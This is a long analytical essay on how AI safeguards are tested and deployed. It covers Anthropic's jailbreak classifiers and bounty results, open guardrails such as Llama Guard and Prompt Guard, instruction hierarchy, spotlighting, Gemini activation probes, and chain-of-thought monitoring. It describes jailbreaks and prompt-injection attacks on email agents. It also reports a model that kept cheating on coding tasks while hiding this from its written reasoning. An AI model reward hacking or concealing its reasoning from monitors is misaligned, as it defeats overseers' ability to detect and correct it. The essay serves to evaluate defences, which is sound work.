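Further red-teaming revealed a weakness in the design. One classifier read the user's messages and another read Claude's answers, so neither could catch an exchange that looked harmful only as a whole. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), a workshop paper on stopping a model from helping to build a bomb, had already found separate input and output classifiers inadequate. The classifier it proposed instead, which reads the transcript, did better in some respects but also failed.

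Cunningham and colleagues switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made serious vulnerabilities about half as common, but needed 50% more computation. To save money, the team then built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.

In the final system, the first stage is an activation probe, as in Google DeepMind's cascade, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

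*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Computation added (oldest system = 100) | Share of production queries refused |
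|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to establish a rate. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. At the cascade's rate, the chance of one or none would be 48%.

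These percentages treat every query as an equally good and independent attempt, which overstates how much the test can show. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the cascade and the final system. The results suggest that the final system is harder to break than the oldest one, but they provide almost no evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade.

The cascade's record calls for caution for another reason. In the bounty, no single jailbreak for it got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no such result for the final system, but it also doesn't say that the same experts attacked it, so a bounty that turned up no universal jailbreak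 may again have missed what they would find.

The reduction in computation is much better supported. The final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, less than a twentieth of what the oldest system added. Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would have 500 refusals a day.

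Anthropic announced the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop. That compares it with the 0.38 figure from the January 2025 preprint, which came from an earlier system and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The separate classifiers that later ran on production traffic refused 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than theirs and slightly higher than the cascade's. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham's team defines it as a share of all queries, so some of the refusals may have been warranted.

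### Who did the checking

The successor paper passed peer review at ICLR 2026, but the reviewers may not have assessed the final system. The abstract on the conference website describes the cascade, with a 0.036% refusal rate, as the new system and the probes as a closing exploration. The abstract in the published proceedings describes the final system, with a 0.05% refusal rate. The paper probably changed during or after review, since the shadow deployment did not end until January 1.

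The strongest external evidence comes from people who attacked the classifiers for money, most of whom were outsiders. But Anthropic chose the questions, designed the grading, set the rewards and decided what counted as universal. In the February 2025 contest, Anthropic rather than an independent judge ruled that two of the four people who had answered all eight questions had not found universal jailbreaks. That ruling may well have been right.

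Haize Labs, Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI institutes also red-teamed various versions. Anthropic thanks them in its publications but does not report their results separately.

The measurements of refusals and compute use, the tests on stored attacks and the retest of rapid response were all internal. Outsiders would need Anthropic's classifiers and traffic to reproduce them, but they can reproduce the experiments in *Rapid Response* because Peng's team released its attacks, defences and test code.

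Some of the most useful evidence came only after release. In January 2026, Anthropic published a paper reporting the 0.073% refusal rate, measured during the first week of use on production traffic. The same paper reported human tests of exchange classifiers on Claude Opus 4, which showed how much the original design had been missing. Anyone who used Claude Opus 4 in its first months had to trust the company on both points.

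### A narrow jailbreak with large consequences

In 2026 Anthropic extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, where the original argument fits less well. Claude Fable 5, released in June, came with classifiers against dangerous uses in that field. On June 12, days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related model Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

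In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other public models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, also thought the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. Anthropic later restored access with updated safeguards and published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

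Anthropic had a reasonable case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks when the danger was a biological weapon, because an amateur would need weeks of detailed help to build one. In cybersecurity a single answer may do harm, and Peng's team warned against relying on quick repairs in such cases. A good record against universal jailbreaks is therefore less reassuring in cybersecurity, and the government did not find it sufficient.

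Another outsider claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Other users complained that the safeguards were triggered too easily. The blogger thezvi found in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made the system switch the user to an older model.

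For Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests. The 0.05% from the shadow deployment is therefore a poor guide to how often the classifiers block requests to these newer models.

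## Open-source guardrails

Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, open-source guardrails are available for anyone to download, try on new examples and build into a product. But a company can also install one without testing it and rely on its makers' measurements.

### From paper to product

Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for conversations with chatbots, has gone all the way from preprint to deployed safeguard. On December 13, 2023, Meta posted the paper *Llama Guard* along with the code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Download sites show the weights beside a model card, where the makers describe the intended use, test results and limits. Other programmers write packages that make the model easier to install, such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, whose *Llama Guard* page refers readers to Meta's model card. Companies such as Cloudflare build the model into services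 for customers who may never see the paper.

A product has inherited validation when the evidence for its safeguard comes from tests someone else ran, usually on other data and sometimes on another version. This avoids a lot of duplicated work and is reasonable if the new use closely resembles the tested one.

### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a language model that takes a conversation and a plain-language list of prohibited categories. It labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates. A developer can change the prohibited categories without retraining the model.

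The first version of Meta's classifier covered six categories of harmful content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Meta took 13,997 user messages from a dataset that Anthropic had published, had a Llama model answer them, and asked its in-house red team to label both messages and answers. It trained the classifier on a random three quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest. Some categories had very few examples. Only 89 messages concerned self-harm, so the test set contained about 22 of them.

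Meta scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area summarises this trade-off in one number, and a perfect score is 1.

On user messages from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. This comparison favoured Llama Guard because OpenAI's service followed a different policy, which had no category for illegal weapons, for example. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real messages to a chatbot, Llama Guard's lead was smaller, at 0.626 to 0.588. The measure tends to fall when harmful messages are rarer, and nearly half of Meta's own examples were harmful, so not all of the drop from 0.945 reflects less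 accurate classification. Even so, Llama Guard would probably have scored below 0.945 on a company's own traffic.

Llama Guard 4 was released on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. It covers 14 categories and can also read images. Meta's card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, gives results only from an in-house test. In English, the model caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for most products, though Meta's test may contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic.

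In seven other languages, the model caught only 43% of harmful answers, with 3% false positives. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which describes version 4 as the latest, tells developers to write in English when they submit text with an image, and leaves them to test other languages. It also excludes images made by generative AI, which is a weakness in a filter for AI products.

### What the next company tests

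*Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps, 2025) announced in August 2025 that Cloudflare had added Llama Guard 3 to a service that screens messages before they reach a customer's chatbot. Llama Guard 4 had been out for four months by then. Radwan and Deschamps describe extensive tests of whether the system could handle the expected load, but they report no test of how accurately it classified messages, which leaves Cloudflare's customers to rely on Meta's accuracy results.

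Cloudflare's engineers also designed the system to go ahead with whatever checks have finished if one takes longer than two seconds. Meta's tests don't cover this choice, which keeps chatbots quick but presumably lets some messages through before Llama Guard has classified them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because parts that work correctly alone can create new weaknesses in combination.

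Other companies present themselves more as distributors. NVIDIA, for example, offers Llama Guard 4 in its catalogue with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model, and refers users to Meta's model card.

Red Hat retested Llama Guard 4 after compressing it to use less memory, a step that can change a model's answers. It ran the original and compressed models on the same public datasets. On one set of harmful prompts, recall fell from 77.6% to 76.1%. Users of the compressed model therefore have direct evidence that it lost little performance, at least on those datasets.

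### Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall

Prompt Guard screens text for attempts to manipulate a model, whatever their subject. These include jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads). Meta released the first version in July 2024 and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, in April 2025. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, both of which label text as either benign or malicious. Meta dropped the first version's separate label for injections because it was too broad to be useful.

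Meta tested both generations on a private benchmark made from datasets not used in training. The results are on Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* page. Version 1 scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 98.7% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught just 21.2% of attacks, because a small group of harmless prompts scored higher than most of the attacks. The second figure matters much more in a product where nearly all messages are harmless.

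At the same threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. Meta attributes the improvement to a training method that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts. The smaller model is weaker outside English because its base model had no multilingual training. Meta warns that attackers may find ways round both models, so these figures should not be read as results of an adaptive test.

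Prompt Guard 2 is one of three parts of LlamaFirewall. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a last line of defence for AI agents. The second part reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked the agent or that it has strayed from its task. The third, CodeShield, scans the code an agent writes for insecure patterns. Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production when the paper came out, so the lag from preprint to deployment was negative, although the team called the reasoning monitor "still experimental".

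The team tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents encounter planted instructions. According to the summary *Cybersecurity for Agents*, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. In a separate test, the reasoning monitor caught 83% of attacks, with 2.5% false positives. Outsiders can install the monitor but can't reproduce that result, because the dataset is proprietary.

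### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for connecting such filters to a chatbot. Developers can add checks, or "rails", at five points: on the user's message, on the course of the conversation, on documents the system retrieves, on the tools it uses and on its answer. A rail can call one of NVIDIA's classifiers, another company's service or the chatbot's own model.

A 2023 paper introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, and the current version in November 2026 was 0.24.1. How well the toolkit protects a chatbot depends on what a developer puts into it, so no single accuracy figure could describe that protection. NVIDIA supplies a program for running evaluations and sample results for a demonstration bot. It also warns that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a particular product.

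According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, until version 0.24.0 the toolkit could treat a content-safety check as successful when it had failed to read the classifier's reply. It could also return a passing result when the requested checks could not run at all. No test of the classifier would find these faults, so a classifier with excellent published results could still give no protection in these cases.

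NVIDIA says its content filter, Nemotron Safety Guard, is a fine-tuned Llama model. Llama Guard is also based on a Llama model, so a developer who combines the two filters may find that both miss some of the same harmful content.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes changeable policies further. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, for example about fake product reviews, and the model reasons in writing about whether a text breaks them. OpenAI released it in two sizes as a research preview on October 29, 2025, after early testing with the online safety group ROOST, Discord and two other companies (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Microsoft also offers the smaller model to its cloud customers (*gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*).

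The hardest of the reported tests gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these scores suggest. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for the actual test.

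The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses in its own products. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the same test, so its record in production is only indirect evidence for the open models. The gap was smaller on ToxicChat, where the open models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, against 81.3% for Safety Reasoner. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and these scores cannot be compared directly with Llama Guard's 0.626 on the same collection.

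Eight of the technical report's ten tables show how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against but tested because anyone can download them. The multilingual test, for instance, covers 14 languages but measures answers to general knowledge questions, not classification. OpenAI also carried over its earlier finding on the worst harm someone could do with the underlying gpt-oss models. This is inherited validation too, but OpenAI explained that it thought the finding still applied because the new training had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

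In the chatbot tests, when a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. This decline may also matter for classification, because texts submitted to a filter can contain instructions aimed at the filter. OpenAI had no explanation for the decline and did not test whether it affects classification.

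OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its guardrail models, and that running these models on all content is slow and expensive. In its own products, it uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates.

### Independent comparisons

Meta publishes the weights of its guardrails, so other organisations have been able to test them. The table shows their results beside Meta's. Mozilla.ai's figures come from the *Prompt Guard* page of its documentation.

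| Guardrail | Test set | Tester | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | In-house, English | Meta | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | In-house, seven other languages | Meta | 43% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | AdvBench Behaviors | Red Hat | 93.1% | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 | AART | Red Hat | 77.6% | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 | AdvBench Strings | Red Hat | 70.9% | Not measured |
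| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | Private, English | Meta | 97.5% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Gandalf | Mozilla.ai | 97.3% | Not measured |
| Prompt Guard 2 | NotInject | Mozilla.ai | Not measured | 3.2% |

Red Hat's recall figures for Llama Guard 4 are all higher than Meta's own, but the test conditions were easier in one respect. The F1 score on AART, 0.874, is exactly what a recall of 0.776 gives when precision is perfect, and the same holds for the two AdvBench sets. Precision is perfect when a test contains only harmful prompts, because a filter cannot raise a false alarm, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. On BeaverTails, which also includes harmless exchanges, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.732.

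Mozilla.ai's results for Prompt Guard 2 vary even more. The model caught nearly all the attacks in Gandalf, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. On a third set, from the company deepset, its F1 score was only 0.235, which is what it would get if it caught 13% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The most likely explanation is a difference in definitions. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions, while the deepset collection seems to count more kinds of prompt as attacks. A user who applies the broader definition would still find that the filter misses most attacks.

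NotInject contains harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. The 3.2% false positive rate on it is respectable for such a difficult test, but it is about three times the false positive rate at which Meta reported its 97.5% figure.

Results are less settled for uses far from the original one. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai points out that most guardrail models learn from an agent's inputs and outputs, not the steps in between. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares six guardrails on AI systems that act in physical surroundings, using five kinds of jailbreak and two underlying models. It finds a consistent trade-off between stopping attacks, letting legitimate tasks through and running efficiently. It also finds that simply merging information from text and images weakens the safety signal. A company choosing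 a filter for a robot would learn more from this comparison than from scores on chatbot messages.

### When someone finds a weakness

Meta invites users to report faults through its bug bounty programme, web forms or the code-sharing site GitHub, depending on the kind of problem. For vulnerabilities in Prompt Guard 2, Meta says it will look into improvements for future versions. Any improvement comes as a new model, which every user has to install.

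The old model usually remains available. In September 2026, about 17 months after Prompt Guard 2 came out, Meta's original *Prompt Guard 86M* was still on Hugging Face, with 4,494,080 recorded downloads. The record does not give the period, and one automated system can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. By Meta's own measurement, the original model misses almost four in five attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

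Old versions are worth keeping because researchers need them to reproduce earlier results, and removing one could break products that load it automatically. A prominent warning instead would avoid both problems. On the documentation page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta says only that developers "should migrate" to the new version. The page doesn't include the 21.2% figure or a vulnerability identifier, the public number that lets security tools find affected software.

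News of a weakness has to pass through even more steps to reach users when another company distributes the model. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* catalogue page still offered version 1 in 2026, with Meta's original argument that the filter was typically worth using because less motivated attackers resort to common tricks. Other people have uploaded copies of newer Meta guardrails to Hugging Face, and these copies would stay online if Meta withdrew the originals.

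Meta has some idea of who downloads the model from its own page, because it first asks for a name, country and employer, but it cannot see those employers' customers. Its licence requires products that contain the model to display "Built with Llama", from which a customer can identify the model family but not the version.

By default, NVIDIA collects the version number of each running copy of NeMo Guardrails, so it could estimate how many still have the faults corrected in version 0.24.0. But it deliberately collects no names or internet addresses, so it cannot use this data to warn anyone about the faults. Users have to read the release notes to learn about them. Upgrading can also mean rewriting code, because version 0.24.0 removed a feature that some custom checks relied on.

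A hosted service can avoid much of this because its operator can replace the model for every customer at once, but the operator still has to decide to do so. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page shows that the company still offered Llama Guard 3 to developers in 2026.

### Releasing a guardrail early

The strongest argument for early release is that outsiders find things the makers did not report. Nobody outside Meta could have discovered how badly Prompt Guard 2 does on the deepset collection if Meta had kept the model private. Early versions can also improve later ones. Meta used attacks from the red-teaming of earlier versions to train Prompt Guard 2. Small companies that cannot label thousands of examples also get a filter they can adapt, which may be much better than none.

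The argument against early release is that users mistake a research artefact for a finished product. Meta called its first list of categories a "sample taxonomy", and OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard a preview. Such warnings can easily fail to reach customers, who may see only a switch marked "block unsafe prompts". Open weights also let attackers practise in private on an exact copy of the filter.

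Releasing a guardrail's weights has a real drawback, because attackers can practice against it in private. The confusion between research and product has more to do with the companies that turn one into the other. Keeping the weights secret would not make these companies test more, and it would prevent outside results that could correct their claims.

A company can fairly easily find out how an open guardrail performs on its own users' messages. Cloudflare lets customers log flagged messages before they start blocking any, which is a form of shadow deployment. The log records the verdicts but not the messages, so a customer has to match the verdicts with its own records to find out how many flags were wrong. It also has to read a sample of the messages the filter let through to find out what the filter missed, since the log covers only flagged messages.

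## Findings built into vendors' products

A company that downloads an open guardrail can run it on its own data and keep using the version it tested. It has less control over a safeguard that a vendor trains into a model or hosts. The company can send inputs and see the outputs, but it can't inspect the safeguard itself, and the vendor may change it at any time. To judge whether the safeguard works, the company has to combine its own tests with the published research and whatever the vendor discloses.

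### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

A chatbot usually reads text from several sources at once. The company that built it writes general instructions, users type their questions, and tools such as web search return text that anyone could have written. Wallace and colleagues argued that many attacks work because models give all of this text the same authority, and they trained a model to rank instructions by source.

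The researchers used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into instructions at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, which is safe but would hinder an agent that needs to follow the directions on an online form.

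The team then compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained with these examples and one without. The examples improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. The new version also refused more harmless requests in two tests built to provoke unnecessary refusals. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

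OpenAI put the method into GPT-4o mini three months later and wrote that the method helps the model resist jailbreaks and prompt injections, but gave no test results. The figures in the preprint are for an older model. Customers couldn't repeat the preprint's comparison to measure how much the method helped, because they had no version of GPT-4o mini without the training.

Security researchers could still test how the finished model behaved. Four days after GPT-4o mini launched, Willison (2024), in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, relayed a finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that the model's instruction hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

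Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the ranking with simple conflicts about format, such as a developer's instruction to write at least ten sentences and a user's instruction to write fewer than five. GPT-4o mini did best of the six models, obeying only the higher-ranked instruction in 45.8% of cases on average. This is hardly better than chance. GPT-4o mini followed such instructions about 85% of the time when given only one, so it would have scored about 43% by picking one of the two at random.

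Some of the other answers followed neither instruction, so the model didn't necessarily obey the user in all of them. OpenAI had also presented the method as a defence against attacks, and a harmless disagreement about length is not an attack. But developers who assumed GPT-4o mini would reliably put their instructions first were wrong.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) later described several ways this training can go wrong. A model may rank the instructions correctly but still fail a task because they are too complicated. A language model that grades the answers makes mistakes, and the model in training may learn to refuse almost everything. OpenAI therefore wrote new tasks simple enough for a short program to grade.

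An internal version of GPT-5 Mini trained on these tasks scored 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, up from 0.83. Its score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the developer and the system-level rules that outrank it. OpenAI labeled one set of results "No capability regressions", but in that set a measure of how much people prefer the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The company also released the training tasks, so outsiders can now compare an open model trained with them to one trained without them. They could not make that comparison with GPT-4o mini.

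### Microsoft's spotlighting and Prompt Shields

Microsoft's spotlighting also deals with untrusted text, but it changes the text and the prompt instead of the model. Hines and colleagues tested three versions. *Delimiting* puts symbols before and after the untrusted text, and *datamarking* puts a symbol between its words. *Encoding* rewrites the text in a code such as base-64, which capable models can read. In each version, the prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

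The team generated 1,000 documents with planted instructions, all variations on one simple attack whose success was easy to count. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled it well, so the team recommended it only for the most capable models. The team advised against delimiting because an attacker who learned the prompt could easily defeat it.

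In the announcement to Azure developers that month, Zarfati nevertheless called delimiters "a natural starting point". He said datamarking worked better but gave no figures and did not mention encoding. A developer who read only the announcement could easily have chosen delimiters, which he and his coauthors had advised against.

Two later tests were harder. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a Google DeepMind test of a form of datamarking on Gemini 2.0, using attacks that software had refined over many attempts. The marking was only marginally successful, even though the software had refined the attacks against a model with no defence. A plain warning placed after the outside text did much better. Google used a different model, stronger attacks and slightly different marking than Microsoft did, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the different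 results.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the other test, a public contest led by Microsoft researchers. The test was adaptive because the 839 participants knew in general terms how each defence worked. They made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send a message without permission. About 29,000 distinct prompts succeeded, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defence in place. Combining several defences made success much rarer.

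The contest also included Prompt Shields, the Microsoft filter that now offers spotlighting as an option. Microsoft trained it on private data, so even the organisers treated it as a black box. Text classifiers, which include Prompt Shields, caught only 60–68% of attacks, while a language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%. Microsoft updated Prompt Shields between the contest's two phases and says it keeps updating it for new attacks. These updates probably help, but they also mean any published result soon describes an old version.

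The built-in version of spotlighting has less evidence behind it than this list of tests suggests. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry*, it uses base-64 encoding, whereas Google and the contest organisers tested datamarking. Only the original experiments tested encoding, and they used a fixed set of simple attacks on models from 2023. Microsoft's page also omits the advice to use encoding only with very capable models, although this matters less now that most models are better than GPT-4 was then.

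Microsoft discloses that encoding a document increases the number of tokens it uses, which raises costs and can push a large document over the size limit. It also says that the model's responses sometimes mention the encoding to users who didn't ask about it. In June 2026, a year after its release, the feature was still in preview and off by default.

Customers can switch spotlighting on and off and compare the results, which nobody could do with GPT-4o mini's training. They can also set Prompt Shields to record attacks without blocking them. But according to Microsoft's overview of its guardrails, spotlighting doesn't yet work for agents, so adding it to a guardrail applied to an agent has no effect. This is a serious gap, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction can send emails or change files.

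Microsoft combines spotlighting with other defences in its own products. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely to succeed, such as spotlighting and Prompt Shields, from design choices that rule out a particular harm. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft designs its systems assuming that some injections will get through, so a customer who copies only the filter gets much less protection.

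### Google's activation probes

In their paper on probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe failures in far more detail than either company did when it released its safeguard. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they trained probes on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tried them on kinds of input not covered in training. Some of these inputs were close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

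The table shows how often five probes failed. The last column is for requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise their purpose.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Anthropic's moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
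| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens in a text and learns which should count most, but in a very long text the average can still hide a short harmful passage. Anthropic's earlier design found nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Training on long inputs solved the problem with long texts, at 22 times the training cost.

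Google's selected probe avoids that cost by looking at ten tokens at a time. If *v* is a token's score and *a* the weight that the probe gives it, the score for the window ending at token *t* is

*s*ₜ = (*a*ₜ₋₉*v*ₜ₋₉ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ) / (*a*ₜ₋₉ + … + *a*ₜ)

and the score for the text is the highest *s*ₜ anywhere in it. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a text of 900,000 each score 5, the rest score −1, and all weights are equal. The average for the whole text is still about −1, but the highest window scores 5.

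Taking the maximum score creates a different problem, because each extra token in a long text is another chance for a false alarm. One probe that used the highest single-token scores flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs. Averaging over ten tokens makes it harder for one odd token to trigger the probe.

The team also had a program called AlphaEvolve write and test about 2,500 probe designs. The two kept for comparison also relied on maximums, which is some extra evidence that the fix suits the problem. Choosing the best of 100 training runs helped much less than choosing a better design.

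The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and did no better than the ordinary attention probe on disguised requests. Many of the results have wide error bars, and the team could not say which of its top designs was best.

Kramár and colleagues don't say which design or threshold Google uses in Gemini, or how often the deployed probes flag users, so customers can't assume that the 3.0% and 1.2% apply to Gemini. Most of the test data is also private. Outsiders can repeat the team's additional experiments on open models and public data, but the ordinary attention probe did very well on the public data, where training and test inputs were alike. Repeating only those experiments would therefore not reveal the failure that led to the new design.

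### Leaving written reasoning alone

Some safeguards are rules about what developers should not do. One is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since the model may learn to disguise its reasoning.

OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Later that year, researchers from several companies and institutes published a joint warning, asking developers to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor.

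OpenAI now relies on such monitoring to catch misbehaviour in its models, including agents it uses internally. The company's researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they aim to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning. The word "strong" leaves some room for interpretation. Customers cannot observe whether a company follows the rule, because a breach happens during training and the finished model may look the same.

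OpenAI itself accidentally broke the rule. In reinforcement learning, a model called a grader often scores another model's answers, and those scores shape what the second model learns. OpenAI built a system to check its past training and found that some graders had access to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

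OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm, and showed a draft of its account to the non-profit Redwood Research before publishing it. Redwood then published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised.

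OpenAI's main evidence was that the graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and that the models' scores on tests of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. OpenAI also repeated the training without the mistake for the smaller GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in monitorability, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

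Redwood's main objection was that these tests could miss a rare but important change. If a model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, that would happen in about 15 of every million training attempts (0.1% of the 1.5% that were affected). The graders' average scores would hardly move, and results on the monitorability tests might not change, but the model could still learn not to mention such goals. Redwood thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had taught the model to hide goals of this kind or similar warning signs.

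Whether 15 in a million is enough to matter depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The company described experiments in which similar pressure on the reasoning had little effect, and nearly all of them involved more affected samples than the released models had. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, which did not include rare admissions.

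The review improved the public evidence, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. But it still depended on trust, because OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the scenario with rare admissions was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood wrote that the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

The monitorability tests have also had faults. One test compares 30 answers a model gives under normal conditions with 30 it gives when something encourages it to misbehave. OpenAI's old method kept every problem on which misbehaviour rose, including those where it rose by chance. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to choose the problems and the rest to measure monitorability. With this change, a worrying fall in one test turned out to be noise. OpenAI has released the code and most of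 the test data, and has promised to include monitorability results in its system cards.

OpenAI's conclusion about its accident is consistent with its 2025 experiment. The experiment penalized the model directly for what it wrote. In the accident, the graders' input included the model's reasoning, but the reasoning apparently had little effect on their scores.

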